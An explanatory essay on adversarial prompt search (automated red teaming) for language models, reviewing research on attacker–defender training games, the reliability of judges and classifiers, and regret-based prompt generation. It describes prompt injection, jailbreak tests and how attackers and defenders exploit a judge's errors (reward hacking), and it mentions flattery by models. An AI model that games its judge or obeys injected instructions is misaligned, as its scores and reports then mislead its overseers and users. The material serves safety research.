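# Can adversarial prompt search improve helpfulness and honesty as well as harmlessness?

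## How adversarial prompt search works on harmful replies

Adversarial prompt search is a way to find and fix faults in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. One model, the attacker, writes prompts meant to make another model, the defender, answer badly. A judge decides whether each answer is a failure. The judge can be a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories), an ordinary program, a person or another language model, and its verdict is usually a score. Developers then train the defender on the prompts that made it fail. The search step is also called automated red teaming, after the older practice of having people attack a system before outsiders do.

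Researchers first developed adversarial prompt search to find harmful replies and related security failures, and it is now used for that purpose outside research. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained with about as much computation as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI had already used weaker precursors in training each production model since GPT-5.2. The paper focuses mainly on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or an email that the model reads while working for someone else.

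People mostly want an assistant to do what they asked, get its facts right and not flatter them. Whether adversarial prompt search can also improve a model in these respects depends a good deal on how the search works on harmful replies, and explaining that requires a few terms from the training of language models.

### Training terms and the three aims

A prompt is the text that a user or developer gives a model, and the answer is the text the model produces. A model that has had only its first training, on a very large body of text, continues the prompt rather than really answering it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the properties of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B,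 which had further training, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

Fine-tuning is further training of a model. In its simplest form, developers choose a smaller set of prompts with good answers, and training on them adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until it tends to produce similar text.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When answers are judged by human taste, people cannot score every one, so developers collect a limited number of human comparisons between answers and train a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective" and warns that training tends to over-optimise it.

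The usual goals of this training come from an Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), which defined an AI system as aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task and asks for details it lacks. An honest one gives accurate information with the right degree of confidence, so that claims it makes with 80% confidence are true 80% of the time. It also does not misrepresent its abilities. A harmless one avoids offence and discrimination and declines to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb.

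Askell and colleagues chose helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness because they were simple, memorable and seemed to cover most of what people want. They conceded that all three are partly subjective and that they conflict, most plainly when a user wants help harming someone else. They considered honesty the most objective of the three, so more of its training might be possible without human input, but adversarial prompt search started with harmlessness.

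At first, people wrote the adversarial prompts. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers talked with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. Some workers chose the more helpful and honest reply. Others tried to provoke harm, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery or by coaxing out toxic language. A preference model trained on these choices supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. Models trained only for helpfulness were far easier to attack than models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

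### A model that writes the test questions

Finding attacks by hand is slow and expensive, and people miss some of them. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) give the example of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which sent racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers after users provoked it with an attack its makers had overlooked. The paper's solution is to have a language model write the attacks.

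The attacker writes a question, the target answers it, and a classifier estimates the probability that the answer is offensive. The attacker and target were both versions of Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and a hand-written introduction turned the target into a chatbot. The classifier was a much smaller version of Gopher, fine-tuned on conversations in which paid people tried to provoke chatbots.

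Perez and colleagues compared four ways of producing the questions. The simplest, zero-shot generation, used no handwritten tests. It gave the attacker only the start of a list, "List of questions to ask someone: 1.", and let it continue. This produced half a million distinct questions, and the classifier marked the replies to 18,444 of them (3.7%) as offensive.

Stochastic few-shot generation adds five of those earlier questions to the list before the attacker continues it. They are chosen at random, with a strong bias towards high classifier scores, so the new questions resemble the old successes. This raised the failure rate and kept the questions about as varied as before. The supervised version, which fine-tuned the attacker on the successful questions, had a similar failure rate but less variety.

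The last method was reinforcement learning, with the attacker's reward based on the classifier's output. If *r* is the estimated probability that the reply is offensive, the reward was −log(1 − *r*). This is about 0.7 at *r* = 0.5 and about 4.6 at *r* = 0.99, so the reward was much larger for near-certain offences than for borderline ones. Text without a question mark received −3. Another penalty kept the attacker close to its starting behaviour. At the weakest setting of that penalty, more than 40% of the questions drew offensive replies, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The attacker had come to rely on asking Gopher what it would do if nobody could see it, which Gopher answers badly.

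With a somewhat stronger penalty, the questions were about as difficult and varied as those of paid human attackers. About 36% of the human questions were offensive in themselves, compared with at most 19% of those from reinforcement learning and 2.3% of those from zero-shot generation. A user could plausibly trigger many of these failures without meaning any harm.

The team used the same method to find quite different faults by changing the judge. One judge, a program that looked for 13 consecutive words from Gopher's training data, flagged 1,709 of the replies to the original half million questions. To find phone numbers, the team wrote a new opening line for the attacker and used a simple text pattern as the judge. Of 100,000 replies, 3,206 contained a phone number, and some of the numbers belonged to real people.

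Perez and colleagues proposed repairs for Gopher but did not retrain it. The repairs included deleting offending passages from the training text (one joke about dyslexic people occurred there 546 times) and training the model to avoid its bad replies. They acknowledged that the classifier can mark good answers as failures, which a second check may catch. It can also miss real failures, which is a worse problem because nobody then looks at them. For later work, they suggested training the attacker and target together, so that the search would keep finding new failures as training repaired the old ones.

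### A game in which both sides learn

To measure an attacker, researchers commonly use the attack success rate. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a standard set of tests for such attacks, define it as the share of test prompts on which a classifier finds that the target produced the harmful behaviour in question. Joint training takes a quantity of this kind and lets the two models pull it in opposite directions:

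$$\max_{\pi_A}\;\min_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_A,\;y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\left[J(x,y)\right]$$

Here $\pi_A$ is the attacker's policy, which gives the probability of each prompt it could write, and $x$ is a prompt drawn from it. The defender's policy $\pi_D$ gives the probability of each possible answer $y$ to that prompt. The judge's failure score $J(x,y)$ is high for a bad answer and low for a good one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the prompts and answers the two models produce. Training adjusts the attacker's parameters to raise that average and the defender's to lower it. This makes the game zero-sum, meaning that one model's gain is exactly the other's loss.

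$J$ is the only term in the formula that refers to the quality of an answer, so the formula includes no standard of quality outside the judge.

Recent papers set up this game in several ways. *MAGIC* (2026) uses two separate models and freezes one while the other learns. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also alternates between two models. GPT-4.1 scores each reply from 0 to 1 for how far it fulfils the harmful request, and the defender's reward is one minus that score. The defender also gets ordinary requests, with a reward for helpfulness, so that it can't get a high reward overall by refusing everything. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) uses a single model as both attacker and defender, and converts a judge's safety score from 1 to 5 into complementary rewards for the two roles.

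OpenAI's version is often not strictly zero-sum. GPT-Red receives a reward when its attack follows the rules and achieves its goal. The rules might, for example, let it alter one search result but not the search tool. The defender receives a reward when it ignores the injected instruction and finishes the user's task. Where possible, programs check the outcome, such as whether the model revealed a secret PIN. For requests that a model should refuse, the judge scores the answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

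Training against an attacker that also learns seems to make a defender more robust. In a smaller controlled experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three opponents: a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could try out its attacks on the defender and refine them, and an attacker that trained alongside the defender. The defender trained against the third opponent improved fastest and ended up most robust on test examples kept out of training.

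### Self-RedTeam

The most fully documented academic case is Self-RedTeam, which appeared in 2025. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes its rewards, proofs and comparisons in detail. One model plays both attacker and defender, with different instructions for each role. The authors use a single model because it saves memory and because a model that attacks itself may expose its own blind spots rather than those another attacker happens to favour.

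Each round begins with a seed, a plain request from a public collection called WildJailbreak. Half of the 26,000 seeds are harmful, and half are benign but resemble harmful ones, such as a request for a program that reads public government files. The model first acts as the attacker, rewriting a harmful seed to make its purpose harder to spot or a benign seed to make it look suspicious. It then acts as the defender and answers the rewritten prompt. It reasons in private before writing in each role, and the opponent sees only the final text. Half of the seeds go straight to the defender unchanged.

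WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters, then labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. These three labels determine two separate rewards or penalties for the defender.

| Prompt | Defender's reply | For harmlessness | For refusing or answering correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | + | + |
| Harmful | Answers without harmful content | + | − |
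| Harmful | Answers with harmful content | − | − |
| Benign | Answers without harmful content | + | + |
| Benign | Refuses | + | − |

The attacker receives the opposite of each entry. It also earns a bonus when the classifier judges that the rewritten prompt is still harmful or still benign, like its seed. Both sides earn a small reward for following the required format. These rewards depend heavily on the labels. In the second row, for example, a defender that turns a harmful request towards something safe and useful loses part of its reward unless WildGuard labels the reply a refusal.

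Liu and colleagues prove that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. Suppose an unsafe answer scores −1 for the defender and a safe one, including a bare refusal, scores at least 0. If some prompt still drew an unsafe answer, the attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's average score at −1. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, so this would not be an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not show that training ever reaches an equilibrium. The theorem also defines a safe answer as one that the reward model scores as safe.

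The figures below compare training against an attacker that changes its prompts with training on a fixed set of prompts. They are attack success rates, in per cent, for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the largest model in the study. Training for both versions also included ordinary question-and-answer examples to preserve their conversational skill.

| Test of disguised harmful requests | Before training | Fixed prompts | Self-play |
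|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 74.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 |
| WildGuardTest | 16.9 | 12.2 | 8.0 |
| HarmBench | 13.1 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| DAN ("Do Anything Now") | 21.7 | 10.4 | 10.6 |

Self-play beats training on fixed prompts on three tests and ties on the fourth. The widest gap in percentage points is on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the seeds. On two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the advantage on HarmBench disappears. The fixed prompts appear to have been the plain seeds, which would mean the comparison model was not trained on disguised requests. Some of the gain may therefore come from training on disguised requests rather than from an adaptive attacker. Self-play also produces more varied attacks than training an attacker against a frozen defender. An attacker trained that way ended up using a single tactic in 86% of its attacks, compared with 30% for the most common tactic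 under self-play.

Liu and colleagues give fairly good evidence that the defender did not just learn to satisfy WildGuard without becoming safer. That would be reward hacking, raising the judge's score without improving what the score is meant to measure. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with a different classifier as judge, it did slightly better on 8 of 11 safety measures than the version trained with WildGuard. They also attacked the 14-billion-parameter model with PAIR, a method that refines its prompts over many attempts, and the success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8% as judged by HarmBench's own classifier. So the improvement does not depend on the quirks of one judge, though the substitute judges are also models that recognise harm.

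Helpfulness and honesty gained little or nothing. On IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a model has followed instructions about things like length and format, the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 80.4% to 74.3% of prompts. The version trained on fixed prompts fell almost as far, to 74.6%, so the attacker probably did not cause the drop. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the score went from 51.8% to 51.2%. These results are about what one would expect, because none of WildGuard's three labels concerns whether a statement is true or how well an answer meets the user's instructions. The game gave a small reward for keeping the private reasoning and the final answer in a prescribed format, but none for accuracy or for meeting a user's own demands about length or layout.

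In principle, the remedy is to replace $J$ with a different judge, as Perez and colleagues did when they searched for phone numbers. They also observed that a hate speech classifier will not detect misinformation. Pattern matching works for phone numbers but cannot detect a confident falsehood, an answer changed to flatter the user or a claim that the model itself does not believe. A poor substitute may be worse than none, because the attacker and the defender both benefit from the judge's mistakes. Even for harm, Mazeika and colleagues found that many commonly used classifiers failed on simple but unusual cases, such as a reply that begins with a refusal and then complies. The judge's verdict is used to select the attacker's prompts, reward both models and usually measure the result, which leaves open how the method performs without a good judge.

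## What makes a failure easy to judge

A very simple judge can reliably detect one thing and still be nearly useless for detecting what developers care about. Perez and colleagues also searched for replies in which Gopher gave out a US social security number. Their judge was a text pattern, and it matched 1,006 replies containing 825 different numbers. Only 32 of those numbers occurred in Gopher's training data, and 31 of the 32 looked like fakes, such as 123-45-6789. The pattern reliably detected text in the format of a social security number, but it could not detect a leak, because leaked and invented numbers have the same format.

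### Four properties of a crisp judge

"Easy to judge" therefore covers several things that can come apart. Call a judge crisp, for a given kind of failure, if it meets four conditions:

- Visibility: the failure shows in the prompt and the answer alone.
- Agreement: people who look at the same answer mostly reach the same verdict.
- Easy checking: checking an answer takes less skill than writing a good one.
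- Robustness: the judge's errors stay rare in the unusual cases that a search reaches.

Visibility, agreement and ease of checking depend mostly on the kind of failure, while robustness depends on the particular judge. A good score on a standard test is weak evidence of robustness if the test contains only ordinary answers. The table gives a rough assessment of five kinds of failure.

| Failure | Visibility | Agreement | Easy checking | Robustness |
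|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic reply | Yes, given the conversation | High on clear cases | Yes | Moderate |
| Leaked identity number | The format shows, the leak doesn't | High | Yes, with access to the training data | High for the format only |
| False claim | No | Moderate | Often | Low without a known answer |
| Flattery | Seldom | Moderate | Yes, with a second answer to compare | Uncertain |
| Mediocre essay | Yes | Low | Probably | Low |

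Toxicity comes fairly close to meeting all four conditions. An insult appears in the text, and spotting it takes no expertise. But the judge needs to see the earlier turns as well as the reply. Perez and colleagues got poor accuracy from classifiers that ignored those turns.

A false claim usually looks just like a true one. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is as fluent as the same sentence about Canberra, and a reader needs outside knowledge to tell which is true. People also often disagree about whether a claim is true. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) collected 20,000 statements from a version of GPT-3 and had two people label each one as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. The two labels matched for 60.5% of the statements. In 11.7% of cases one person chose "true" and the other "false", and in the rest only one of them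 chose "neither". Labellers can also agree on a false claim, as they did when they marked "Camels store water in twin bags called humps" as true.

Detecting flattery usually requires comparing a model's answers to different prompts. If a user shares a poem and the model calls it wonderful, the praise may be deserved. It would be better evidence of flattery if the model called the same poem weak when the user said a stranger wrote it, but that second answer isn't part of the conversation. A mediocre essay can be judged from its text alone, but its faults are matters of degree and readers weigh them differently.

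Whether checking is easier than answering depends on the task. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, separate computational, aesthetic and factual cases. For many computational problems, checking a solution takes far less work than finding one. In aesthetic cases, readers can recognise great prose without being able to write it, though there is no objective measure to confirm their judgement. To study factual cases, they fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. But when further training changed the answer, the models gave the new answer when asked and still confirmed the old one, so a model in that state would pass an outdated claim if used as a judge.

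Writing a standard for judging answers is a different task from applying it. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) studies models that have to write an answer key, a rubric or a set of software tests. Skill at checking single answers can't make up for gaps in the key, and those gaps affect every later verdict.

### Harm is only partly crisp

Harm seems easy to judge partly because researchers choose clear cases. Mazeika and colleagues designed HarmBench's 510 behaviours to break laws or norms in ways that most reasonable people would object to. People often disagree about less clear cases, and *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) traces the disagreement to several causes. Annotators may misread the task, for example by labelling the user's request when they were asked to label the reply. The policy may be vague, as when a ban on "offensive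 language" leaves unclear whether a model may quote such language for teaching. Or annotators may hold different values. Clearer wording helps with vagueness, but someone has to decide whose values the wording should follow. Developers usually take a majority vote, which hides why the annotators disagreed.

Language models used as judges disagree in similar ways. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six models' judgments of the same answers from GPT-4o mini. On requests involving violence or crime, the judges' safety verdicts were fairly close. On requests for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most answers as unsafe, on the ground that a language model shouldn't give such advice. The other judges were more lenient, and more knowledge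 of finance wouldn't settle the disagreement.

The same experiment shows how raw agreement can mislead. One judge, Command-A, gave matching safety verdicts in 98.7% of comparisons between translations of the advice answers into different languages. But its Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.09 out of a possible 1. Command-A called nearly every answer safe, so its verdicts would mostly have matched whatever the answers said.

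Automated judges of harm do much worse on answers that a search has produced. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) attacked four open models with several methods, using 100 of HarmBench's behaviours. People checked 6,642 answers that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, and found 1,437 of them (about 22%) harmful. Four other judges then labelled a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, and were on average only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. On some behaviours they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong, so polling several judges is a weak safeguard.

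These figures exaggerate the problem somewhat. Every answer in the sample had already triggered one judge, so the sample mostly lacked the plain refusals that any judge would get right. The experiment shows that judges are bad at sorting suspicious answers, but not that they are near chance in general. The narrower finding still matters because suspicious answers are the ones an attacker collects.

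Judges can also miss harmful answers. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing only the style of the answers could raise a judge's false negative rate by as much as 24 percentage points.

### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can turn these weaknesses into a fairly simple argument against using adversarial search beyond harm:

1. Adversarial search needs a judge, since both models learn from its verdict.
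2. Judges of honesty and helpfulness are worse than judges of harm.
3. The search seeks out the judge's errors.
4. So the method will not transfer from harmlessness to honesty and helpfulness.

Adversarial prompt search needs a judge almost by definition, but the judge doesn't have to detect dishonesty or poor quality in general. For some prompts, it can be a program that counts words, or a comparison with an answer the attacker already knew. The relevant evidence is about how much of honesty and helpfulness such special-purpose judges can cover.

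Showing that judges of honesty and helpfulness are less accurate than judges of harm would require comparing the judges' verdicts with trusted labels for each aim, on the kinds of answers a search turns up and not just on ordinary ones. If judges of harm also come close to chance on suspicious answers, the gap in accuracy between harm and the other aims may be smaller than the sceptic assumes.

To test whether a search is finding the judge's errors, people need to relabel flagged answers from the start and end of the search. If the judge flags a larger share of answers by the end but people confirm a smaller share of those flags, the attacker is finding the judge's mistakes.

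Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't necessarily follow. A judge that makes many errors may still reward good answers more often than bad ones, and training on its verdicts may then help, as training on WildGuard's did in Self-RedTeam. A training experiment would settle the matter if it included a held-out test scored by something other than the judge used in training. Mazeika and colleagues found that several earlier papers had reported results on the same measure their method had optimised.

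Casper and colleagues object that adversarial search adds little when a classifier already detects a failure efficiently, because developers can use the classifier to filter the training text or the model's output. Combined with the sceptical argument that a bad judge makes the search unreliable, this would leave almost no use for adversarial search.

For helpfulness and honesty, using a judge to filter answers is often a poor substitute for training on the failures it finds. A filter can block a bad answer but can't supply a good one, and leaving a question unanswered is often unhelpful. Some judges also work only during training. If the attacker builds a question around a fact it has been given, the judge can check the defender's answer against that fact, but it won't have a known answer to check against when users ask their own questions later.

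### Rare failures and false alarms

When failures are rare, a judge that looks very accurate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a defender gives 100,000 answers, of which 100 are failures, and the judge catches 95 of them. If it also flags 2% of the 99,900 good answers, that adds 1,998 false alarms, so only about 4.5% of the 2,093 flagged answers are real failures. If it flags 0.1% of the good answers instead, there are about 100 false alarms, and about 49% of the flagged answers are real failures.

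In general, the share of flagged answers that are real failures is

$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that truly fail, $t$ is the share of true failures the judge catches, and $f$ is the share of good answers it wrongly flags. When failures are rare, $f$ matters far more than $t$. In the example with 2% false alarms, a judge that caught all 100 failures would raise the share only from 4.5% to 4.8%.

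A language-model judge can have a false-alarm rate well above 2%. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on protecting models that take audio input, compares such a judge with human annotators on 500 answers. The judge wrongly flagged 43 safe answers, at least 8.6% of the safe ones, and missed 3 unsafe ones. It tended to flag answers on dangerous topics even when the answers themselves were harmless.

Researchers who know a judge's error rates can correct the failure rate it reports. If $q$ is the share of answers flagged, the true failure rate is $(q-f)/(t-f)$, which gives the correct 0.1% in the example. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses a more elaborate correction that allows catch rates and false-alarm rates to differ between kinds of output. Such corrections are useful for measuring a model, but training requires a verdict on each answer, and a corrected rate doesn't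 identify which 95 of the 2,093 flagged answers are real failures.

### How an attacker moves to the judge's mistakes

So far we have assumed that the judge's error rates are the same for every prompt. An attacker can change the mix of prompts, which makes uneven error rates much more serious. Suppose the attacker can write two types of prompt, and the judge catches 95% of true failures on both.

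| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that truly fail | 40% | 1% |
| Good answers wrongly flagged | 2% | 60% |
| All answers flagged | 39% | 60% |
| Flagged answers that are real failures | 97% | 1.6% |

The defender needs work on type A, but an attacker rewarded by the judge's verdict gets more reward on type B, so training moves it there. The attack success rate rises from 39% to 60% while the share of true failures falls from 40% to 1%. Someone who saw only the success rate would conclude that the attacker had improved. Correcting the total with the error rates measured on type A would move the estimate even further from the truth, putting the true failure rate on type B at about 63%.

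Ordinary validation could easily miss the problem. If only 1% of validation prompts were of type B, the judge's overall false-alarm rate would be about 3%.

The defender then trains on type B, where 99% of its answers were already good. It can reduce the flags only by changing answers that needed no change. When the judge misses a bad answer, the attacker gets no reward and the search moves elsewhere, but the defender gets full reward and learns to give more answers like it.

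Something close to type B happened when Casper and colleagues searched for false statements. They trained one set of classifiers on CREAK, a public collection of true and false claims, and rewarded an attacker when the classifiers marked the target's output as false. The classifiers marked 61% of ordinary outputs and 95% of outputs under attack as false, but the latter had no apparent tendency to be untrue. Many were toxic or violent text that made no factual claim. The classifiers had only two labels, so they could not mark a text as neither true nor false.

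The researchers then used classifiers trained on their own three-label data. The share marked false rose from 30% to 74%, and the attacker converged on American politics, with outputs that resembled political misinformation. This result is better, but that judgment is based on how the samples look, and several were garbled.

The three-label classifiers were not obviously better judges in validation. They identified only 44% of the false statements in their own validation set, while the CREAK classifiers identified 75% in theirs. The two sets differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that average accuracy does not predict well how reliable a judge will be as a reward.

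An attack can exploit a judge's false alarms without any learning. Best-of-N, one of the methods tested in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, makes up to 10,000 attempts at a request, with small random changes to the characters, and keeps the answer that a judge rates most likely to be harmful. With so many attempts, even a judge with a low false-alarm rate will usually flag a harmless answer. In one comparison, Best-of-N appeared to be the strongest attack, but it was the weakest after the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its flags that people had confirmed. Collecting several flagged answers for each request, instead of stopping at the first, made the results more reliable.

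### What a stronger judge would mean

The obvious remedy is a stronger judge. It could be stronger in at least four ways: it could know more, have extra information, have more time to check, or be harder to persuade. Of these, only knowing more generally requires a more capable model.

*Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that judges tend to be better at questions they can answer themselves. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues had 15 models judge one another's answers, as well as their own, to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. On problems of medium difficulty, judging improved steadily with the judge's ability to solve problems. Greater ability made little difference on easy problems, and on hard ones it helped only past a threshold.

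They also found that stronger models' errors are harder to catch. When the answering model was strong, GPT-4o was sometimes no more useful as a judge than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, because neither helped much. This suggests that a fixed judge may become less useful as training improves the defender. More human labels can compensate, but *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that a judge no more accurate than the model under test can at best halve the number of labels needed, whatever method researchers use to correct its biases.

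Extra information can help a judge much more than greater size. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) measured how well judges of mathematics answers agreed with the correct verdicts, using Scott's pi, on which 1 is perfect agreement. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without the correct answer and 0.98 with it. A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 when given the correct answer.

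Judges with an answer key also seem harder to fool. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026) tested padding answers, hedging between several possibilities, and giving the right answer followed by a contradiction. These tricks usually lowered the score. Judges were harder to fool when they gave a verdict of right or wrong than when they gave a score between 0 and 1, and one small judge, Gemma-2-2B, was far too lenient. However, the tricks were fixed in advance, and an attacker that learns might find better ones. An answer key also helps only if the judge uses it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped in reference answers that contradicted what the judges had learned in training, and the judges often failed to follow them.

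More time lets the same model reason at length or check a solution step by step. Zhou and colleagues report some benefit from longer reasoning, although judges still recognised correct answers less often on hard problems. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked the steps of their own solutions to very hard mathematics problems, and on most problems they judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly. So a judge may not need to be as capable as the model it judges, at least where the whole argument is written out. Extra time helps less when the judge lacks a fact, such as whether a social security number belongs to a real person.

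Resistance to persuasion matters because the judge reads the defender's answer. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, added persuasive sentences to wrong mathematics solutions, such as a claim that an expert had validated the work or that the judge had approved similar reasoning before. All 14 judges were susceptible, and average scores for wrong solutions rose by up to 8%. The appeal to past approval raised the scores given by Qwen2.5-72B more than those given by Qwen2.5-14B on all six sets of problems. The models are now old and the effects are mostly a few per cent, but using a larger model clearly did not remove the problem. In debate, where a critic argues to the judge about an answer's faults, a judge that yields to persuasive wording could be less accurate with the critic than without it.

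## Prompts that are hard and prompts that are impossible

When the aim is helpfulness, an attacker rewarded for low scores can easily succeed by writing prompts that nobody could answer well. It might ask for a four-word sentence of exactly ten words, the name of a stranger's cat, or the meaning of a string of random syllables. The attack success rate approaches 100%, but training the defender on these failures teaches it nothing useful.

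A prompt is valid if a good answer to it exists, so that a bad answer is a failure by the defender. Validity depends partly on the judge. If a prompt says "Summarise the attached report" but nothing is attached, a good answer is to point out that the report is missing. But if the judge only checks for an accurate summary, no reply can pass, so the prompt is invalid in the game.

Games about harm mostly avoid this problem because refusing is nearly always a good answer to a harmful request. The proof for Self-RedTeam assumes that the defender can escape any attack by refusing. Ordinary requests have no reply that is always acceptable, and a model that refuses to correct a spreadsheet formula, for example, has failed.

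A little algebra makes the difference clearer. Suppose the judge scores answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for better answers. Let $V_D(x)$ be the defender's average score on prompt $x$, and $V^*(x)$ the best average score that any defender could achieve on it. An attacker rewarded for low scores receives $1-V_D(x)$, which splits into two parts:

$$1-V_D(x)=\left[1-V^*(x)\right]+\left[V^*(x)-V_D(x)\right]$$

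The left bracket is the part of the failure that no defender could avoid. The right bracket is the regret, the gap between the best achievable score, $V^*(x)$, and the score the defender gets. For harmful requests, $V^*(x)$ is close to 1, so the left bracket is close to 0 and rewarding failure is nearly the same as rewarding regret. For ordinary requests, the left bracket can be large. An attacker can also raise it more easily than the regret, because writing nonsense takes less skill than finding a real weakness.

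### Rewarding regret instead of failure

An attacker rewarded only with the regret gets nothing for impossible prompts. If every answer to a prompt gets the same score, then $V^*(x)$ and $V_D(x)$ are equal and the regret is zero, however low that score is. Easy prompts also bring almost no reward, because the defender is already close to the best score. To get a large reward, the attacker has to find a prompt with a good answer that the defender usually fails to give. The defender's task stays the same. $V^*(x)$ doesn't depend on the defender's answers, so the defender can reduce the regret on a prompt only by scoring higher.

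In the following example, the defender answers each of three prompts six times. The regret column is based on the assumption that the best of the six scores is the best achievable.

| Prompt | Scores of six answers | Reward for failure (1 − average) | Regret (best − average) | Spread (best − worst) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0.1 each time | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | 0.9 each time | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
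| Learnable | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

An attacker rewarded for failure would choose the impossible prompt, and one rewarded for regret would choose the learnable prompt.

Using regret to generate training tasks comes from research on agents in simulated environments. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, used mazes as one of their examples. Placing obstacles at random seldom produced a structure worth learning from, while an adversary rewarded for the agent's failures could earn its reward by walling off the goal. Their method, PAIRED, adds a second agent allied with the maze builder. Both agents attempt each maze several times, and the builder's reward is the second agent's best score minus the first agent's average. If the goal is unreachable, both agents fail and the builder earns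 nothing. As the first agent masters simple mazes, the builder has to find harder ones that the second agent can still solve. Agents trained this way coped better with unfamiliar environments than agents trained on random or worst-case ones. The underlying rule of minimizing the largest regret is older, and Dennis and colleagues credit it to the statistician Leonard Savage.

This rule also has a proven guarantee. Suppose every outcome is either a success or a failure, and the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the variation within either class. If some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, minimising the largest regret selects a policy that does so too. This suits a program that either passes its tests or fails them. An essay can score anywhere between 0 and 1, with no gap between success and failure, so the guarantee doesn't apply to general quality.

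### eva: estimating regret from the defender's own answers

Nobody knows the best achievable score for an open-ended request, so *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) estimates the regret from the defender's own answers. Its method, eva, has a creator, which corresponds to the attacker, and a solver, which corresponds to the defender. The main version of eva estimates regret as the best score among several of the solver's answers minus the worst, which is the spread in the last column of the table above. The best answer stands in for what the solver could achieve, and the worst for what it still gets wrong.

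One round of eva goes as follows:

1. The solver writes six answers to each of 10,000 prompts. ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, scores them, and the spread of the six scores becomes the prompt's estimated regret.
2. The creator draws a quarter of the prompts, with probability proportional to estimated regret.
3. A language model writes variations on these prompts, for example by adding a constraint, demanding more steps of reasoning or moving to a related topic. The new training set is 80% rewritten prompts and 20% original ones.
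4. The solver answers the new prompts and ArmoRM scores the answers. Training then makes the best answer to each prompt more likely relative to the worst, using a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

The creator adapts to the solver only through its choice of prompts to rewrite. It is not trained, because Ye and colleagues thought that training it directly on regret might be unstable. As a result, eva searches less aggressively than the methods used to find harmful replies, and its rewriting instructions ask for prompts that people could understand and answer.

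The solver was Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model already trained to follow instructions. The original prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public collection written mostly by people. The main test was Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests on which one version of GPT-4 compares the solver's answers with those of an older GPT-4. The table shows the share of comparisons the solver won.

| Training | Win rate on Arena-Hard (%) |
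|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 41.3 |
| One ordinary round of DPO | 51.6 |
| Second round, rewriting prompts with low estimated regret | 52.3 |
| Second round, rewriting prompts with high variance of scores | 54.8 |
| Second round, rewriting prompts chosen uniformly | 57.5 |
| Second round, rewriting prompts with a high average score | 58.5 |
| Second round, new human prompts without rewriting | 59.8 |
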